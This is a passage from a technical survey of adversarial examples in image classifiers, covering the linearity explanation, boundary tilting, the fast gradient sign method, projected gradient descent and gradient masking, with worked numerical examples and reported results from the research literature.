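They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, using interpolation and adding a little noise. They trained a linear SVM on each version, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels, both are RMS distortions of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was hardly any easier on images with more than fifty times as many pixels.

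Whether the ratio stays constant depends on what the extra pixels contain. Suppose that every pixel value is 0.5 and the weights are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The score then has a typical size of 0.05 × √n, because its terms mostly cancel, while the aligned shift at ε = 0.25 is 0.025 × n:

| Pixels | Typical score | Aligned shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, random weights | 1.4 | 19.6 | 14 |
| 40,000, random weights | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
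| 40,000, an enlarged copy of the 784-pixel case | 71 | 1,000 | 14 |

In the enlarged copy, each original pixel becomes a block of about 51 similar pixels with the same weight, so the score and the shift both grow by a factor of about 51. The experiment with enlarged digits was close to this case, since interpolation adds pixels but almost no information. It refutes the claim that more pixels always make a classifier easier to fool, but it doesn't show what happens when the extra pixels add real detail.

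Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested that case in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026). They shrank large images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, so that the larger versions contained real detail. The images were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the network had to match to the generator that made them. They trained 192 networks, each on images of one size, using four architectures and several defences.

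For each network they measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change was smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64 on all three data sets, by a factor ranging from about 6 for food to over 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

The number of pixels grew 39-fold between those sizes. The mean squared change needed would fall by the same factor in the case with random weights, and would not fall at all in the case of the enlarged copy. The measured factors lie between the two, as one might expect, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar but not identical. More pixels seem to make real image classifiers easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks, and they did not measure how linear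 the networks were.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that a linear classifier can have 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. In their toy problem, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly. It learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right, so an attack on a black-sided image brightens the right half evenly. That half is mid-grey at the boundary, and beyond it the image starts to look like the other class. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to change every pixel on the right by about 0.5, which is a large change.

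The 5,000 small changes do add up here, but the two classes differ in the same 5,000 pixels, so their scores are equally far apart. The dot-product argument gives the size of the shift. Whether that shift is enough to change the classification depends on how far apart the classes are in the direction of the weights, which linearity alone doesn't determine.

In Tanay and Griffin's own account, natural images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate two classes on the sheet and still lie almost flat against it. Every image is then close to the boundary in a direction that leads off the sheet. Because natural images hardly vary in that direction, tilting the boundary this way barely affects accuracy on them.

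They give a numerical example with normally distributed data that has a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of the images. If the low-variance direction is at right angles to the line between the two class averages, the tilt also cuts the distance from each average to the boundary to about a sixth, so the classifier becomes much easier to fool while its test accuracy stays almost the same.

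Tanay and Griffin traced this tilting in linear classifiers to overfitting. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its training data. They measured the tilt as the angle between each SVM's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. The angle was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. The weakly regularised SVMs had the smallest adversarial perturbations, which looked like random noise.

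That resemblance matters because of a further objection. The perturbations that fool ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin conclude that linear classifiers usually have a weaker kind of adversarial example, from which we can learn little about deep networks.

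In the 2013 measurements on MNIST, the linear classifier with the weakest weight penalty was no harder to fool than the two networks with hidden layers, and the strongest penalty more than doubled the distortion needed to fool it. These results are consistent with Tanay and Griffin's view of regularisation, but they suggest that the contrast between MNIST and photographs is partly due to the data.

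Tanay and Griffin also suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of boundary tilting, again caused by overfitting, but they did not test this on any deep network. If they were right, better regularisation should help, but Goodfellow reports that weight penalties, added noise and averaging over several models all failed. Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation stopped working even for their linear SVM once they rescaled the pixels before training, and they admit that no one knows how to regularise deep networks effectively.

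### Counting the linear regions

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the input space of a piecewise-linear network and finds every point where the network switches from one linear function to another. Earlier work sampled points along such lines and could miss some switches.

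They applied the algorithm to the line from a test image to an FGSM example that the network misclassified, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line crossed many linear regions, so the network was not exactly linear over that distance. They then compared it with a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of measurements on normally trained networks, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as the random line, but for a quarter of the lines the ratio was 0.99 or less.

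Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the argument does not need exact linearity, because a line could cross many regions whose slopes are almost the same. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line. The mean error was above 250%, so the gradient an attacker computes at the start poorly describes the network a short distance away. They conclude that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

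This refutes the strict version of the hypothesis, but a weaker version can survive large changes in the gradient. The total change in a logit is the average of g·δ along the path from x to x + δ, so only the part of the gradient along δ matters. The rest can change enough to make the gradient error very large without affecting the outcome. FGSM works as long as the gradient points, on average, in roughly the right direction, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's error figure doesn't measure.

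Their other finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. In networks trained to resist attacks, the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions, so the more robust networks were also more linear. A linear function is easy to fool only if its slope is steep compared with the lead of the correct class. In the approximation above, the label is safe when that lead is larger than ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the lead's gradient. A network can meet this condition and still be linear if it is almost flat around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur don't know whether having fewer regions makes a network robust, whether robust training produces fewer regions as a side effect, or whether a third factor causes both.

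### Random networks and what remains of the account

The strongest support for near-linearity comes from proofs about networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) showed that most random ReLU networks whose layers shrink in size have adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this is about 2% of the image's norm, ignoring a constant factor.

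Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain why this happens in networks with two layers. They scale the inputs to have length √d. The output and the gradient are then both about 1 in size, whatever d is, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length can therefore change the sign of the output, and that step shrinks relative to the input as d grows. They describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

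*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. It also showed that if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. The paper leaves open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and the 2019 measurements suggest that they often do not.

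Near-linearity may not be necessary for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that a step along the gradient finds adversarial examples in random networks of any width, without first showing that the network is approximately linear near the input. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples partly resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps. If these networks were linear, one step of size ε would produce the worst perturbation within the budget, so further steps would not help. They are therefore not linear at that scale, but they still have adversarial examples.

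Some recent work treats the linear explanation as settled. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on altering images so that networks cannot learn from them, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. This measure can't test the explanation because it assumes that linearity and vulnerability are linked. A network with a steep gradient would also lose accuracy under FGSM, even if its slope changed often.

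The arithmetic from 2014 still holds. A perturbation that follows the gradient can add thousands of tiny effects into a large one, which random noise almost never does. The direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, which explains why adversarial examples fill broad regions. The linear account does not explain why training produces gradients so steep relative to the correct class's lead over the others. Boundary tilting is one attempt to explain this, and newer attempts focus on how networks store features or on the shape of the regions they assign to each class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still find no consensus on the mechanism, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of the phenomenon mysterious.

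## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats a deep network as if it were a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a fast way to make adversarial examples. It computes only one gradient, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 was too slow to use in a training loop.

### Deriving the perturbation

The attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most within a max-norm budget ε. Let g now stand for the input gradient of the loss at the original image x, with one entry gᵢ per pixel value. For small perturbations, a first-order approximation replaces the loss with a straight-line estimate:

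L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The attacker can't change the first term on the right, so the problem is to maximise g·δ with every |δᵢ| at most ε. As with the weights of a linear classifier, the maximum comes from giving every δᵢ size ε and the sign of gᵢ:

δ = ε·sign(g)

predicted gain in loss = ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. Moving the first pixel less would not let the second move further, because the max norm limits each pixel separately.

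The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label (the forward pass).
2. Run backpropagation down to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get g (the backward pass).
3. Replace each entry of g with its sign.
4. Multiply by ε.
5. Add the result to the image.
6. Clip values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Nearly all the computation is in the forward and backward passes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that the method requires one call to backpropagation. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass.

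The 2014 formula leaves out clipping. On MNIST, clipping makes the actual gain smaller than predicted, because most pixels are black and an attacker can't darken them further.

### A three-pixel example

A logistic regression classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.8. Its score is w·x + b, and the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The image is x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), its true class is positive, and the budget is 0.1.

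The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.25, so p is 0.56 and the label is correct. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)·w, or about −0.44·w:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.88 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| New value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.10. The probability falls to 0.475 and the label flips. There are eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.1, and only this one produces a negative score. (One other lands exactly on zero.)

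The predicted gain in loss is 0.1 × (0.88 + 0.44 + 0.22), or about 0.15. The actual gain, from 0.58 to 0.74, is slightly larger at 0.17 because the loss curves upwards. The direction is still exactly right because the loss depends on the pixels only through a linear score. In a deep network, both the direction and the predicted gain are approximate.

### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for classifiers with ten classes:

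| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Guessing at random among ten classes gives an error rate of 90%. The linear classifier did worse, because FGSM pushes each image away from its correct class. The maxout network got about a tenth of the altered digits right, but it was far more confident in its mistakes than the linear classifier was.

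Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a budget of ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. This budget is not on the 0–1 scale, so it can't be compared directly with the 8/255 of later papers.

### The panda

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from the 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier built at Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. A radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the image with these figures. The probability of "panda" in the altered copy can be at most 0.7%, so the loss rose from 0.55 to at least about 5. FGSM raises the loss for the correct label without aiming for "gibbon" or any other particular wrong label.

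The perturbation's ε of 0.007 is one step in brightness on GoogLeNet's input scale. There are 255 such steps from black to white, so the scale spans about 1.8 units. On a scale from −1 to 1, each step would be 0.0078.

Later accounts describe the change as smaller than one 8-bit step. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, states that a standard 8-bit PNG file can't store it. Goodfellow explains that he and his colleagues altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and that this does not alter the 8-bit version of the picture. If so, the "gibbon" printed in papers and textbooks is identical to the original panda, and a network that read it from the file would not be fooled.

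The panda example therefore shows how sensitive the network is, but no one could carry out that attack by uploading a picture. Carlini and Wagner's attack can be carried out that way, because an image file can store its changes to the lowest-order bits.

### Variants

FGSM's sign function comes from the max norm. If the budget limits the Euclidean norm instead, the best step under the linear approximation follows the gradient itself:

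δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂

In the three-pixel example, the FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean norm of 0.17. A Euclidean step of the same length changes the pixels by about −0.15, +0.08 and −0.04. This step lowers the score by 0.40, compared with 0.35 for FGSM, but it changes the first pixel by more than the max-norm budget of 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples.

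A targeted step lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t instead of raising it for the correct one:

δ = −ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, chose the target class t at random or used the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Goodfellow and colleagues also applied a single step to random noise images to make a network classify them as a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

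Another variant replaces the correct label in the formula with the network's predicted label. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this for testing, because a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, add a random start. They first move every pixel up or down by α at random, which gives an image x′, and then spend the rest of the budget on a gradient step from there:

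x + δ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

This still takes one gradient computation. If the loss were a function of a linear score, the random start would weaken the attack, because random changes cancel on average. On the three-pixel classifier, a random start with α = 0.05 brings the score below zero in only two of the eight possible cases and exactly to zero in one other, while the plain step always brings it below zero.

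### Measurements on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a later Google network, with ε measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255. Even an ε of 2 halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where people can't recognise the images either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM for ε from 2 to 32, compared with about 22% on clean images.

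In one experiment, Kurakin and colleagues also printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light and fed the cropped photos to the network to test whether the attack still worked. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting and discarded the few that the software could not locate in the photos.

| ε (levels) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered images | Accuracy on photos of clean images |
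|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |

Printing and photographing the images undid most of the attack at ε = 2 but hardly weakened it at ε = 16. FGSM images withstood this better than images from multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this is because repeated steps produce subtler changes, which a camera destroys more easily.

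### Where one step fails

On ImageNet, the error rate barely changed between ε = 2 and ε = 32, although the predicted gain in loss is 16 times as large at ε = 32. With the targeted step towards the least likely class, Kurakin and colleagues even measured a rise in accuracy, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. If the logits were exactly linear, accuracy could not rise with ε, apart from the effect of clipping, because the region where the correct class has the highest logit would be convex, and an image that leaves a convex region along a straight line never re-enters it.

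This happens because the loss curves within the budget. Suppose the loss changes by 40t − 400t² when every pixel moves a distance t in the FGSM direction. The slope at the start is 40, so the predicted gain for a step of 0.1 is 4, but the actual gain is 4 − 4 = 0. The largest gain along that line is 1, at a step of 0.05, which the full step overshoots.

An attacker can catch this by trying several shorter steps in the same direction, at the cost of one forward pass each. That doesn't help if the gradient at the original image points the wrong way. Tramèr and colleagues compared a single targeted step with an iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.13. The single step reached about 19% of the loss that the iterative attack did. (They write "within 19%"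 of the optimum, but they call the figure a ratio and treat lower values as worse.)

Their random start is evidence of the same problem. At a budget of 16/256, it raised the error rate of Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, and it also strengthened the attack on the two other undefended networks they tried. The attack improved even though random changes used half the budget, so the gradient a short distance from the image must have been a better guide than the gradient at the image itself.

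FGSM also fails when the gradient vanishes. Multiplying the weights and bias of the three-pixel classifier by 100 changes no image's label, because the label depends only on the sign of the score, so the same perturbation still flips the label. But the score of the original image is now 25, and p is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A program that computes the gradient as −(1 − p)·w then gets zero for every pixel, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and the classifier wrongly appears robust.

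The output of a model built from decision trees is constant within each region and jumps at the borders. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a related attack on XGBoost, a tree-based classifier. The attack estimates the gradient by nudging each input slightly, then takes a sign step. The estimates were near zero almost everywhere, which made their signs, and therefore the step, effectively random.

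Gradients can be masked even when they are large. Tramèr and colleagues found that an Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks had larger gradients on average than the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply near each image that they pointed in a useless direction. Adding a random start to the one-step attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps.

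### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use FGSM mostly for quick robustness checks and to generate training examples with little computation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls it the most widely used attack for evaluation and makes it the main gradient-based part of a security score. The score's other parts include a simplified attack that needs no gradients, because a model that resists FGSM may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) uses FGSM alongside random noise and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

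A low error rate against FGSM may only mean that the attack is weak. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that FGSM often finds suboptimal adversarial examples and names PGD as the standard benchmark. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes a way to rank networks without attacking them, and compares its rankings with those from PGD and AutoAttack but not FGSM.

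Researchers also use FGSM as a baseline for speed. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), it produced six to nine attack attempts per second against three language models. It succeeded in 6% of attempts on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B and in 22% on Qwen2.5-3B, with wide margins of error (0% to 14% for Qwen3-4B).

Adversarial training runs the attack on all the training data, so the attack's speed matters more than its strength. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the long training times of multi-step attacks as the reason for using FGSM. However, *SORA* (2026) reports that within a few epochs of FGSM training, a network's robust accuracy under PGD can drop to 0% while its accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly, so testing only with FGSM would miss the loss of robustness.

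## Projected gradient descent: many small steps inside the budget

FGSM takes one step as large as the budget allows, following a gradient that may be a poor guide even a short distance from the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, computes a new gradient at the image it has reached, and repeats. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside.

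### Iterated FGSM

Kurakin and colleagues published the iterated version of FGSM in 2016 as the "basic iterative method". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also lists it as BIM and I-FGSM. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and applies

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The 2013 PDF attack had already combined gradient steps with projection back into the allowed region, but it followed the gradient itself rather than the signs of its entries.

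Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 8 this means ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its range. On ImageNet the method produced better adversarial images than FGSM for budgets below 48 levels, but larger budgets did not improve it further. A targeted version, which repeatedly lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

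### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues added a random start in 2017 and called the attack by its name from optimisation theory. (PGD descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) Against a max-norm budget, it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
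3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If desired, restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs fools the network.

The gradient in step 2 has to be computed at the current image, xₜ. The formula printed in the 2017 paper instead has the original image x inside the gradient. Read literally, it would use the same gradient at every step. Each pixel would then move in its FGSM direction until it reached the edge of its range and stay there, so with enough steps PGD would end at the FGSM image. That reading must be wrong, because PGD does far more damage than FGSM in the paper's results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) writes the formula with the gradient at xₜ, as Kurakin and colleagues had done.

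PGD differs from the basic iterative method mainly in its random start. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the two attacks as essentially the same, except that PGD restarts from many points to explore more of the loss.

### Projection

Projecting an image means replacing it with the nearest allowed one. Under the max norm the allowed images form a box, and each pixel has its own range. Projection therefore clips each pixel separately:

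new value = min(1, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, current value))

Under the Euclidean norm the allowed images form a ball around the original. If the perturbation is too long, projection shrinks it without changing its direction:

δ becomes δ·ε / ‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ > ε

Suppose δ is (0.3, −0.4, 0), which has length 0.5, and the budget is 0.25. The Euclidean projection halves every entry and gives (0.15, −0.2, 0). A max-norm budget of 0.25 would instead clip the entries to (0.25, −0.25, 0), which changes the direction. After rescaling, the attacker still has to clip the pixels to the valid range, but this can only bring them closer to their original values, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

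The step also depends on the norm, as in FGSM. Under a Euclidean budget, each step has length α and follows the gradient instead of its signs.

### One pixel through seven steps

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of ε = 8 brightness levels and seven steps of α = 2. Take a pixel value that is originally 100, so it must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose that the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive at every step except the fourth:

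| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 7 | + | 110 | 108 |

Without projection the pixel would end at 113, a change of 13 levels. Seven steps of 2 can add up to 14, so the attack needs projection to stay within the budget of 8. The extra steps are deliberate, because a pixel may need to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign once other pixels have moved. A pixel that starts from its original value reaches the edge in four steps, which leaves three for reversing. However, seven steps can't cross the whole range, which is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at 92 and always moves up only gets to 106.

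### What the extra steps achieve

The earlier example of a curved loss, where moving every pixel a distance t changed the loss by 40t − 400t², shows why small steps help. A full FGSM step of 0.1 left the loss unchanged, while a step of 0.05, the best distance, would have raised it by 1. Steps of 0.02 take the image to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.06, where the slope is negative. The attack then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, and at both points the loss is 0.96 higher than at the start.

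Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on two CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained only on ordinary images. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the other. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with ε = 8 levels:

| Attack | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| FGSM with a random start | 19.6% | 25.1% |
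| PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The wide network gets almost none of the images right under PGD, but someone who tested it only with FGSM would conclude that it still gets a third right. Most of PGD's gain over FGSM comes from the first few steps, and 13 further steps lower the accuracy by just 0.6 percentage points. Each step requires one gradient computation, so 20-step PGD takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

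### Many peaks of nearly equal height

PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, and it can stop at a local maximum, where no small step increases the loss further. The loss might be much higher elsewhere in the box. Mądry and colleagues therefore studied these local maxima in networks trained normally and networks trained on PGD examples.

Madry et al. first ran PGD 20 times on each of several images, each time from a different random point. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and soon levelled off. They then took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers.

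The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, and the angles between their perturbations were close to 90 degrees. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, two random points lie about 1.4 apart in the Euclidean norm (ε·√(2n/3), with n = 3,072), which is about 40% of the distance between opposite corners. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so no method that follows only that gradient could have found them.

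Similar loss values don't guarantee the same label, and on MNIST restarts mattered even though the losses were concentrated. Against a network trained on PGD examples, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 runs reduced it to 90.4%. Durgule found a related problem in a small study on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Average loss rose similarly for two adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the label first changed distinguished the networks better.

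### The first-order conjecture

From this evidence, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input (a first-order attack) will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher need only be secure against attackers with realistic computing power. Almost all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so they regarded this class of attack as, in some sense, universal for current practice.

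They accepted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist, but argued that gradient methods would hardly ever find them. Results from 100,000 starts support this for ten images, though every start used the same algorithm and the same loss, cross-entropy. The paper also includes a small test with another loss. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples kept an accuracy of 45.8% against 20-step PGD and 46.8% against 30 steps on the loss that Carlini and Wagner recommend. That agrees with the conjecture for one network. Whether the conjecture holds for other networks depends on whether their gradients are useful at all.

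### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as in the PDF detector of 2013 or the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains an operation that has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Moving a pixel from 0.43 to 0.431 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the rounding with a smooth function in the backward pass.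 Rounding hardly changes the image, so the identity function works as the replacement, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes against two defences, the attack was useless against one and many times weaker against the other.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence uses randomness, such as shifting or resizing each image at random. The gradient from one draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

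Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation through this loop multiplies many factors together, so the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the defences on their own, and broke the seventh partially, reducing it to 55%. Adversarial training with PGD did not obfuscate gradients and kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

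### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack has got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
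- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images, although it could replace the image altogether.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although the larger region contains the smaller one.

One of these signs appears in the 2017 paper. Seven-step PGD reduced the ordinary wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 4.1%. When Mądry and colleagues made the images against one such network and tested them on a separately trained copy, the accuracy was 0.0%. The difference is small and the two figures may come from different networks, but it suggests that PGD failed on a few images where a successful change existed. Very confident predictions with vanishing gradients are one possible cause.

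Researchers began to treat the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

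### Step sizes and losses

PGD can also fail because of its settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) single out the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as causes.

With a fixed step size, the attack can jump back and forth across a peak, as it did between 0.04 and 0.06 in the example above. A smaller step would get closer to the peak but explore less of the box. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so adding hundreds more does not make the attack much stronger.

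Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks whether to halve the step after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. In the example, halving the step from 0.02 to 0.01 at 0.04 would take the attack exactly to the peak at 0.05. APGD also carries over part of its previous movement into each new step.

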